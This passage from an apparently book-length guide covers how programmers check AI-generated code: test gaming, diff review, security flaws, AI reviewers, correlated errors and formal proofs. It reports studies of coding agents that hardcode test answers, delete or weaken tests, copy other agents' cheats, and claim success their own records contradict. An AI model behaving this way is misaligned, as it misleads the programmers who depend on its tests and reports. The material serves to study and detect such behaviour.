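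The people who wrote these tests were checking one particular change to their own project, so they had no reason to allow for other solutions. Anyone who gives old tests to an agent, or demands 34, 33 and 33 when 33, 33 and 34 would do, can run into the same problem and may need to correct the failing test instead of the code.

### When agents game the tests

An agent that faces a wrong or very difficult test can report the problem, or it can make the test pass without doing the task. It may write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers, or it may weaken, skip or delete the test. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

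Training is probably part of the cause, since reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the automatic check. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after such training. In every pair, the trained model gamed its tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. In the coding tasks, one test expected a wrong answer, so a model could pass every test only by deliberately writing incorrect code. Models that noticed a mistake could give up instead.

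Measured rates of test tampering vary widely with the situation, but serious cases seem to be uncommon in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one session, the agent deleted a test it couldn't get to pass, then announced that it had converted the project's tests to a new system. The 2% covers all kinds of exaggerated success, so tampering with tests must be rarer.

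Models cheat far more often when a task can't be done honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters coding tasks so that models can pass only by cheating, and found that leading models did so frequently. *Section 4a*, an online digest of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that model cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rate to 20%. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the same instruction lowered the rate only from 45% to 37.5%.

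Agents are also more likely to cheat on tests after seeing another agent's cheat succeed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When a cheat was rejected but left in the shared record, most agents still copied it. A team whose agents share a repository should therefore remove such code instead of only marking it as rejected.

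Studies disagree about whether better models game tests less. *ImpossibleBench* found that stronger models generally cheated more. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *SpecBench*. They had agents build 30 large programs, such as databases and compilers, with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combined them. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on the visible and hidden tests, and the worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

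Gaming explains some of the gap. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. But an agent can also leave a gap without cheating, if it fails to make its features work together, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating the whole gap as gaming. Stronger models should be better at making features work together, whatever their tendency to cheat. The gap still matters to the programmer, because in either case the visible tests overstate how well the program works.

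The newest models appear to cheat less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that about 0.06% of training episodes on a large group of coding tasks ended in rewarded cheating, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. In these episodes, the model obtained answers or hidden tests from outside the task and scored points for it. Attempts were far more common, and a classifier flagged 20% to 28% of each model's episodes on the tasks shared with other recent models. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (December 6, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

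A programmer can look for gaming in the diff, starting with the test files. A deleted test, a looser comparison or a new instruction to skip a test needs an explanation. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts editing the test files as cheating in its experiments, but not reading them. This is reasonable, since agents often learn what the code should do by reading the tests. In the code itself, a special case for the exact values in the tests, such as a branch in `split` for 100 cents and three accounts, is suspicious.

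The programmer can also make the tests harder to game by preventing the agent from editing the test files and telling it to report any test that seems wrong. The programmer can keep a few tests outside the repository until the agent has finished, as in *SpecBench*. Property-based tests help too, because a stored answer for three equal accounts doesn't help with a hundred bills that Hypothesis generates as it runs.

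## Reading the code critically

The last version of `split` passes every test, so the company asks an agent to use it in the billing program. Some of the accounts belong to outside firms that rent rooms in the building, and the company collects their shares by direct debit. The agent adds this function:

```diff
+def charge(total, accounts, batch):
+    shares = split(total, [a.area for a in accounts])
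+    for account, share in zip(accounts, shares):
+        log.info("account %s: %d cents", account.number, share)
+        batch.add(account, share)
```

The function splits the bill among the accounts by floor area and adds one debit per account to a batch, which the company later sends to the bank. The agent also writes a test that charges three accounts and compares the batch with the correct shares. All the tests pass, and the amounts are right.

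But the line with `log.info` writes every firm's bank account number to the program's log, a record that programmers use to track down faults. People who have no access to the payment records can often read the log, and many companies copy their logs to an outside monitoring service and keep them for months. The tests check only the batch, and a person trying out the program sees only correct charges. Someone reading the diff can ask why the program logs the account number when an internal customer number would do just as well. A test could search the log for account numbers, but few people would think to write one before noticing the problem.

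### A procedure for reading a diff

The quickest checks come first, because they may show that the rest of the diff isn't worth reading yet.

1. Start from the intent. Reread the request before opening the diff, and note what should change and what should stay as it is.
2. Check the scope. Go through the list of changed files and find a reason for each one. If the request was about shipping prices and the agent has also edited the login page, ask why before reading further. Read the removed lines too, since other code may need them.
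3. Send back a change that is too large to follow. Ask for smaller pieces, with renaming and tidying kept separate from changes in behavior.
4. Follow the data. For each value that enters the new code, find out who controls it and everywhere it goes. The account number in `charge` goes to the bank, as intended, and also to the log.
5. Look at what happens when something fails. Code that catches every error and carries on can make a refused debit look like a successful one.
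6. Check permissions. Ask who can trigger the code and whose data they can reach. Make sure the program actually runs the check, since a function called `require_admin` protects nothing if no other code calls it.
7. Check dependencies. For each new package, confirm the name and the publisher, and ask whether the project already has something that does the job.
8. Look for duplicated and leftover code. Search the project for an existing function that does the same thing. If a billing program has two rounding rules, someone will eventually correct only one of them.

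Code can run successfully without doing what the programmer asked for, and comparing the result with the request can expose this. In *party of one for code review*, the programmer Kent Beck phrases the necessary question as "You asked for X. This code does Y. Are you sure?" LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) describes how Sam Aaron, who develops music software, asked a model to run the sound engine SuperCollider inside a web browser. Half an hour later he had a working demo that made sound, but the model had substituted its own synthesizer for SuperCollider.

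This comparison is easier if the prompt stays with the change. In an experiment reported in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), the code was shown with the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and 14 of the 32 practitioners used the prompt in their review. Some treated it as a requirement to check the code against, and others used it as documentation.

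Beck also reviews code to keep it in a form that both he and the model can understand and modify. Duplicated and leftover code make that harder. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared programs written by people with programs generated by three models. The generated code was generally simpler and more repetitive, but it had more unused parts, leftover debugging code and high-risk security flaws. The human code was more complex and had more maintainability problems. The models are old by now, but leftover debugging code is still worth looking for, and the log line in `charge` may well be an example.

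Working through a difficult case by hand, such as a bill of 100 cents split among three equal accounts, can help check the lines that matter most. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests written by people and by AI. For AI-written changes, 55.2% considered their own reasoning through critical cases sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. They relied less on test coverage when reviewing AI-written changes.

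One reason to send back large changes is that readers don't necessarily become more cautious when they can no longer follow the code. Rahman and colleagues summarize an experiment by Singh and others, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Greater complexity made them more likely to accept incorrect revisions. Labeling the revision as human or AI had no statistically supported effect.

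### Why generated code is hard to read well

Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that programmers need to understand a system better when they work with AI than without it. Someone who writes a change to unfamiliar code by hand has to understand that code first, or the change will probably fail. Spinellis calls this a built-in control gate. A reviewer given a generated change that already passes the tests can approve it without understanding it, and nothing will immediately show if approving it was a mistake.

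Reviewers also cannot easily judge how well they understand the code. Spinellis cites research on the illusion of explanatory depth, in which students thought they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers much better than their explanations showed. The gap was larger for explanations than for facts or procedures, and reviewing code depends heavily on explanations. Reviewers can test themselves similarly by closing the diff and explaining how the change works, or by predicting the result for an unusual input before running the code.

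The appearance of AI-generated code is also a poor guide to whether it is correct. Spinellis says that people make mistakes in many different ways, and that a reviewer who thinks differently from the programmer will probably notice most of them. But a model produces likely text, so its faulty code tends to resemble correct code. He also expects reviewers to trust the tool too readily, as people have done with automated advice in other fields. He bases these arguments on psychology and how models work, and offers no measurements of code review to support them.

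JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) adds that reviewers usually know which parts of the project a human colleague understands well and which parts that colleague tends to rush. They can also ask the colleague about an odd line and get an answer in thirty seconds. A model writes routine lines and wild guesses in the same confident style. A reader can ask an agent for its reasons, but it will generate a plausible explanation the same way it generated plausible code.

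Telling reviewers that a model wrote the code seems to change how long they look at it more than how they read it. Khojah and colleagues took human-written code from two open-source projects and labeled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. They then tracked participants' eyes during reviews of four short Python files. Participants looked at labeled passages for longer, up to 60% longer for more complex code. But the jumps between the points where their eyes rested stayed about the same length, which suggests that they read no more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't score how many the participants found, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

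Surveys give a different impression because they record intentions. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% of respondents said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. If some doubt remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. But those blocking figures only apply when reviewers have doubts, and Spinellis worries that they feel too little doubt.

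### How many faults readers find

Few experiments have yet measured how well people find faults in generated code. One of the most useful, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), tested 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chatbot's help, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in both methods and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them. A typical fault added one to a number, reversed a condition or swapped a plus for a minus.

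| Code | Faults found | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 33 seconds |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 42 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87 seconds |

The participants hadn't known that they would have to find faults later, so they had no special reason to study the code as they wrote it. A reviewer opening an agent's finished change is in much the same position as participants reading the unseen code, most of which was also generated. Those participants missed a third of the faults, even though the methods were short and they knew there were faults to find. Of their 134 markings, 17 were false alarms, compared with 3 of 127 when participants checked code they had written by hand.

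If reading were the only check and half of a model's drafts contained one fault each, a quarter of the drafts accepted by a reader who caught 67% of faults would be wrong. If the reader caught 80%, a sixth would be wrong.

Using the chatbot may still have been worthwhile, because it saved participants time. They needed 14 and a half minutes on average to program with it and almost 25 minutes without it. They then spent only half a minute longer looking for faults in the code it had helped write, so their weaker understanding added little time on such small tasks. It mostly led them to miss faults. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially, and one described the procedure as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

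Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in their handwritten code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot code. The faults were changes to code that had worked. A model's own mistakes may be harder to see, because no correct version ever existed. The chatbot used a fairly small model, and the study didn't cover coding agents, which usually leave the programmer less involved in the code.

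Oertel and colleagues partly contradict Spinellis on how well programmers judge their own understanding. Participants who rated their understanding of a solution one point higher, on a scale of one to five, found faults about 20% faster, so the ratings are of some use. But 27 of the 33 people who gave ratings put their understanding of the chatbot code at four or five, and the group still missed a fifth of its faults, so a high rating doesn't guarantee that a reviewer has found them all.

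Beginners have a much harder time. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), students understood the generated code in only 52 of 160 tasks (32.5%). In another 55, they understood what the program was supposed to do but not the code that did it. They did worse when the code contained bugs.

People still cite figures on reading code that Capers Jones published in 2008. According to LeadDev, he found that formal inspections discovered 60% to 65% of the hidden defects in software, while most forms of testing discovered about 30%. In a formal inspection, several people prepare separately and then go through the code together, so a quick look at a pull request will probably find less. The 30% is also for a single form of testing. Three forms that each caught 30% of defects, independently of one another, would together catch about 66%. On the same assumption, a 60% inspection and one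 of those forms of testing would catch 72%. The figures support doing both, but they come from a time when people wrote nearly all code by hand.

Readers also get tired. Liz Fong-Jones of Honeycomb, a company that makes monitoring software, told LeadDev that people who review code all day start to approve everything. A catch rate measured over four minutes with a short method won't apply to the thirtieth change someone reviews in an afternoon.

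### Code that works and is not secure

Requests usually describe what a program should do for its intended users. They often leave out security, which concerns what the program must not allow anyone else to do. The order search in the first section, for example, worked for every honest customer but was insecure.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested generated code for both function and security. They collected 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the code around each one from its project. Agents then had to rewrite a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the result worked, and separate tests carried out a real attack on it.

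Claude Fable 5 produced working code for 91.1% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 25.1%. The attack therefore succeeded against 72% of its working solutions. The other five models produced working, secure code for 16.4% to 24.7% of the tasks.

Code can run successfully and still contain a serious security flaw. Kimi K3 was asked to rebuild a Java component that imports files in YAML, a text format for data. It wrote 207 lines of code and its own test program, which it extended to 33 checks after finding and fixing an error with damaged files. The component passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. It read the files with a standard loader that creates any kind of object a file specifies, so anyone who uploads a file can use it for an attack. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safer setting of the same loader and passed all the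 tests. Someone reading Kimi K3's code could find the flaw by following the data from the uploaded file to the line that loads it.

Agents did best against memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for some data, where 34.3% of all attempts both worked and were secure. A careful programmer includes the checks that prevent these errors without being asked. Agents did worst where security depends on a rule that the instructions don't contain. The logged account numbers are an example of information exposure, a family of weaknesses in which a program reveals data to people who shouldn't see it. Of the 144 attempts in that family, 88.2% worked, but only one (0.7%) was also secure.

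A general reminder to write secure code helps, but not with every kind of vulnerability. When Wu and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder, the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and almost as many solutions worked as before. Results for information exposure remained among the lowest. The agent still had no way of knowing which data the company considers confidential, so "never write bank account numbers to the log" is a better instruction than "make it secure".

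Other benchmarks give much better results. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a trial of Claude Code with the model Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks, and *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reproduces figures from BaxBench, a set of 392 tasks in which models build the server side of an application. None of the prompts behind these figures asked for security:

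| Test | Code that works | Code that works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% |
| BaxBench | 86.2% | 56.1% |
| 48 tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% |

The choice of tasks probably explains much of this spread. The Last Secure Code Benchmark takes every task from a place where a real program had a vulnerability, and it favors complicated cases and severe kinds of weakness, so the results do not show that three quarters of all generated code is insecure. Some models also reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability, which they would do less often when writing something new. But even in the most favorable row, some working code is insecure, and functional tests would not identify it.

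A reader may find these flaws because they can supply the missing rules. For `charge`, these include who may start a collection, which accounts that person may charge, and who may see the account numbers. Readers can still miss flaws, as did the students who trusted an impressive-sounding security fix that didn't work. If a mistake would be serious, someone who knows security should read the parts where outside data enters and confidential data leaves.

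### The case for leaving code unread

Some teams have stopped reading code altogether. They reason that customers see only what the code does, and that a person reading thousands of lines will miss many of the faults. The time may be better spent on behavior checks that run the same way after every change.

*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) gives a detailed version of this argument. A team can either read every line or build tests rigorous enough to let it treat the code as a black box. Roy's system takes the second approach. An agent uses the product as a demanding customer would, reports whatever breaks, repairs it and proposes the change. Other models review the proposal, and the system merges it without waiting for a person.

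Roy knows that ordinary tests aren't enough for this. In one case, an agent wrote a service for testing trading strategies on past data, along with 38 tests. All the tests passed, but nobody had started the service and sent it a request. It accepted every job and then failed immediately, because the agent had never connected it to any data.

Roy therefore wants tests that compare the outcome with something the author of the code can't fake. One of his products carries out financial transactions on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. Its tests run each transaction on a local copy of the ledger, then check that the balances have changed by exactly the right amounts. For new features, the agent also has to write a card with exact commands and expected outputs, including at least one bad input that the program must reject. A fresh model follows the card without seeing the code or the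 request. Roy uses a weak model for this because a stronger one might work out what the card left out and hide the gap.

Over seven weeks, the system merged more than 1,094 changes to two products, at a tool cost of about $0.38 each. Roy reports that its regression tests found no merged change that had broken anything. Reading each change for ten minutes would have taken about 182 hours, or 26 hours a week.

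StrongDM, a security software company, made the same principle a rule. "Code must not be reviewed by humans," writes its co-founder Justin McCarthy in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026). His team of three found that agents soon took shortcuts to pass narrow tests, such as writing a function that always returned "true". The team now describes complete user stories, which it calls scenarios, and often stores them outside the codebase, where the agents can't reach them. It also had agents build working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs, so the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour without the real services' limits.

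In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside team, which is expensive but very effective. He was surprised that the method was used for software that manages who can access what, since security software is the last thing he would expect people to build from unreviewed code. He was also put off by McCarthy's advice to spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on running models, or about $20,000 a month.

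### What unread code requires, and where it fails

Programmers who don't read the code need a list of everything the product should do, a reliable way to observe whether the product does it, and an environment where it can fail safely. Roy's agents had no access to production systems, real wallets or customer data, and every change was reversible. He advises against his method when it is hard to observe whether the product works, when success is a matter of taste, when nobody can list the requirements, or when a failure would do irreversible harm and no robust outside check exists.

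Much ordinary software fails to meet at least one of these conditions, and even where they hold, the evidence has gaps. Roy says that "zero regressions" means none that his tests detected. He also reports that people most often had to step in when a model combined two conflicting changes and silently undid earlier work. Someone then had to notice the mistake and reverse it. From the 53rd round to the 74th, one product's demonstration tests couldn't detect failures because a key was missing from the test environment. His streak of 16 rounds without a new bug falls within that period, although a different part of the system was checking for those bugs. The record is impressive for its speed, but we can't tell from it how many errors went undetected.

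Roy also cites developers in Huang's study who worked on unfamiliar tasks, but they supervised their agents closely, so the example is weak support for leaving agents unattended.

Behavioral tests can miss problems like the logged account numbers. A test that compares balances before and after a run would pass, because every balance would be correct. It would detect the leak only if someone had included the log in the test, and a person who thought of that would probably have mentioned it in the request. Roy himself says his system can't yet monitor security, speed or fairness on its own. Imitated services have a similar weakness, because a scenario that passes against an imitation of Slack may fail against the real one wherever the two differ.

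It can also be unclear who is responsible for code that nobody has read. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that at StrongDM no human reviewed the code, wrote the test that approved it or built the imitation service it ran against, whereas the law assumes that somebody looked. Fong-Jones asks the practical question of what happens if code that "zero people" understand goes into use. When it breaks in a way the agents can't repair, someone will have to start reading it under pressure.

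How much code to read can therefore vary from one change to the next. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) suggests considering how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will last, and how many people need to understand it. Someone building a weekend project for a dozen users can rely heavily on tests, but a team maintaining a ten-year-old business system can't, even if the diff is the same.

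The billing program contains both kinds of code. `split` takes numbers and returns numbers, and three short rules cover everything it must do, so a programmer who has read the tests carefully can reasonably leave the function unread. `charge` is shorter, but it handles bank account numbers and takes money from other firms, so its five lines are worth the minute they take to read.

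## Letting machines do the checking

A person can read `charge` in about a minute, but agents can produce hundreds of such changes in a day. Software can take over some of the checking. An agent can test its own work, a second model can review the change, and a verifier, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can establish that the code meets its specification. Each method saves people time but misses different errors.

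### Agents that test their own work

After editing code, an agent usually runs the project's existing tests, often adds new ones, and keeps editing until they pass or it gives up. It then writes a summary for the programmer. This uses extra computing but doesn't require the programmer's attention until the end.

It isn't clear that agent-written tests help much. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files in 83.6% of its runs and solved 74.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4% of its runs and solved 71.8%.

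Models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also reran four of them with instructions that encouraged or discouraged new test files. The agents started or stopped writing such files on 37% to 93% of the tasks, depending on the model. The number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant. The amount of computation changed substantially for three of the four models.

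The test files had many more statements that print a value than assertions that check one, which may explain the result. The agents were mostly using the files to see what the code did. But the study counted only new test files. Agents could still run the project's own tests or try something out with a quick command, so the result doesn't mean that self-testing is useless.

The programmer also depends on the agent's summary. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, found that the coding agents sometimes claimed to have completed work when their own records showed otherwise.

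A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to try `charge` on last month's bills, and the agent can't find them. It tries three made-up accounts instead and reports that all the charges were correct. The report is true, but the programmer will think the code has handled real data. It helps to ask for the output of the agent's commands and a list of everything it skipped or replaced, but the programmer still has to judge whether the tests cover the request.

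### A second model as reviewer

An AI reviewer reads the diff and comments on suspected errors. Some reviewers can also search the rest of the project and run the code. The author, or the agent that wrote the change, then decides what to fix. The computing costs little compared with a programmer's time, but someone has to look into each comment, including the false alarms.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's own reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They deliberately let it miss some errors in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that interrupts them for nothing. In their formula, the value of a comment is

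P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking it) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose catching a real error saves an hour, looking into a comment takes three minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. The comment is then worth posting if it has more than about a 12% chance of being right. If it concerns a spelling mistake that would waste two minutes of somebody's time later, it isn't worth posting even when it is certainly right.

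Access to the whole project and the ability to run code helped the reviewer catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. The share of comments that lead to changes only roughly measures accuracy, because an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. It also doesn't account for errors the reviewer missed.

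Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured those misses in *CR-Bench-v2*. They collected 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a bug that the project later fixed. They gave the pull requests to eight review agents based on four models, and to Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist. The best agents found about a third of the known bugs. Two agents based on GPT-5 models found nearly half of the most severe ones.

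Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, even though 78% of its comments counted as useful. A comment was useful if it made any valid suggestion, such as one about style. A team that judged the tool by how sensible its comments were would greatly overrate it.

Catching a third of the bugs is better than it sounds, because people had already let all of them through when the projects merged these pull requests. The figure is thus a rough guide to what an AI reviewer adds after a person has checked the code. In the earlier example, a person read 100 drafts, half of them wrong, and accepted about 16 or 17 of the wrong ones, which made up a quarter of the drafts accepted. If an AI reviewer then catches a third of those errors, 11 remain, and the share of accepted drafts that are wrong falls to 18%. If the AI reviewer were the only check and caught a third of all errors, 40% of the accepted drafts would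 be wrong. Pereira and colleagues therefore recommend that review agents assist people and don't decide what to merge.

The one-third figure is uncertain for several reasons. The models are about a year old, and current ones probably find more bugs. On the other hand, a language model had already removed bugs that it rated impossible to infer from the code. Other models judged whether a comment had identified the bug, and one of them agreed with the majority of three human experts on only 71.7% of a sample.

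A team can run an AI review several times and combine the results. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a study of 1,000 pull requests in which this raised the review's score by up to 44%, on a measure that combines errors found and false alarms avoided. It also cites evidence that AI critics report bugs that don't exist, and that a person working with a critic reports fewer of these than the critic alone.

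Some systems let the second model rewrite the code instead of commenting on it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this on 116 programming problems in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. The reviewer could read the draft but not run it, and had to hand in a final program:

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct programs | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 91.4% | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | $0.39 |
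| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 71.6% | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | $0.44 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three that were wrong but broke 13 that were right. Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review GPT-5.5's drafts, but by their figures, having Claude write the program in the first place costs about half as much and works at least as well. A reviewer that only comments is safer, because the program's author can reject a bad suggestion. Rerunning the tests would also expose many of the programs broken by a rewrite.

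### When two checks miss the same errors

In a LeadDev survey of 377 people in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, Kerner (2026) reports in VentureBeat. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers conclude that they need a separate reviewer.

People usually look at the code as well. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. And 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags, which weeds out false alarms but doesn't catch errors the AI missed. Only 22% said their organizations track defects that get past review, so most have little way to tell how well their reviewing works.

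How much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose 100 wrong changes go through two checks that each catch 80%. The first lets 20 through. If the second check's misses are unrelated to the first's, it catches 16 of those 20, and 4 get through. If it catches only half of the 20, 10 get through, and if it misses exactly what the first one missed, all 20 do. The second check's value therefore depends on its catch rate for errors the first one missed, which can be far below 80%.

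Programs written separately tend to fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed together much more often than would be expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with various agents, models and programming languages. The researchers ran the 48 programs that passed an entry test on a million random inputs each.

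At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 115. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, where different models made mistakes.

A majority vote among three programs still reduced failures a lot. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible groups had no failures. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs, so shared mistakes removed most of the theoretical benefit.

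Using a different model as the reviewer should reduce the overlap, but the evidence that it does is weak. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 pieces of work written by Claude, a third of them code, containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which may just be the better reviewer. Song also has no raw output for the Claude reviews.

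Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that a strong model's mistakes are harder for another model to spot, because a strong model builds a consistent argument on an early mistake where a weak one would contradict itself. In tests on medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even when they weren't told whose it was.

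OpenAI's reviewer and code generator are the same underlying model, so Trębacz and colleagues check whether the reviewer does worse on generated code than on human-written code. They consider it similarly effective on both, since similar shares of its comments led to changes (46% and 53%). But when they gave it less computation, its catch rate fell faster on generated code. This comparison covers only errors that people had already confirmed, so it excludes any that both the model and the people overlooked.

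A different kind of check, such as a test, is probably less likely to miss the same errors than a review by a similar model. If two models both misread a shop's rule of "€50 or more" as "more than €50", a test at exactly €50 will still fail, provided that someone took the expected result from the rule itself.

### Proving that code meets its specification

A proof covers every input the specification allows, not just the ones someone tests. Before code can be proved correct, someone has to write the specification in a formal language. In Dafny, a programming language designed for this purpose, `requires` lines state what must be true before the code runs, and `ensures` lines state what must be true afterward.

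The model then writes the code, often with hints such as loop invariants, statements that stay true each time a loop repeats. Dafny's verifier turns all this into logical statements called proof obligations and passes them to a solver, a program that tries to prove them. If the solver fails, the model receives the error and tries again. Verus works similarly for programs in Rust. In Lean, the proof is a separate text, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

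An agent can try a thousand bad proofs without doing harm, because the proof checker rejects them. Nobody has to read the proof that passes, as long as the system forbids placeholders and unproved assumptions.

Progress has been fast. In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues reported in *A benchmark for vericoding* that general-purpose models could write code and a proof for 82% of specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so these figures allow only a rough comparison. In May 2026, the best model on *VeriContest*, a set of programming-contest problems in Rust, wrote correct code from a description 97.5% of the time. But when given the code and specification, it produced an accepted proof for only 13.8% of the problems.

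Five months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved the code correct for every problem in the collection. They had translated the problems into 1,325 Lean theorems. The typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792.

The newer model and the chance to retry both helped. The 13.8% figure was for a single attempt, while these agents could work on a proof until it passed. When Serbanuta and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus version of 50 problems with especially long proofs, it succeeded on 18 at the first attempt and on 49 within ten attempts.

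Contest problems are short, and proofs about whole projects are harder because the parts depend on one another. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write 43 small projects and prove them correct. Within 90 minutes, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 projects. Those results date from August, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) has since presented a system that nearly reaches the maximum score on current benchmarks.

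Proofs can already save a lot of work on practical software. Tobias Philipp of secunet, a German security company, had agents write encryption and network software in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for proof. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), he reports that the verifier confirmed 49,280 proof obligations. One encryption method took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. Including time spent on review and on improving the agents' instructions, he estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving, though this is a rough figure based on a single comparison.

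### Proved and still wrong

Suppose the company wants to split a bill between two departments with floor areas `a` and `b`. Someone remembers that the shares must add up to the bill and writes this specification, and a model fills in the two lines between the braces:

```dafny
method SplitTwo(total: nat, a: nat, b: nat)
    returns (x: nat, y: nat)
  requires a + b > 0
  ensures x + y == total
{
  x := total;
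  y := 0;
}
```

The type `nat` allows only whole numbers from zero upward. The `requires` line rules out the case where neither department has any floor area, and the `ensures` line specifies that the two shares must add up to the total. The code charges everything to the first department. The verifier accepts this because `total + 0` always equals `total`, and the proof is correct for every possible bill.

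The specification has left out the rule that each share must be less than a cent away from its exact value. For the first department, this can be written without fractions:

```dafny
  ensures -(a + b) < x * (a + b) - total * a < a + b
```

With this line added, the verifier rejects the code. If each department has 50 square meters and the bill is 100 cents, the expression in the middle is 100 × 100 − 100 × 50, or 5,000, far above the limit of 100. The second department doesn't need its own line because the shares add up to the total, so its error is the same size.

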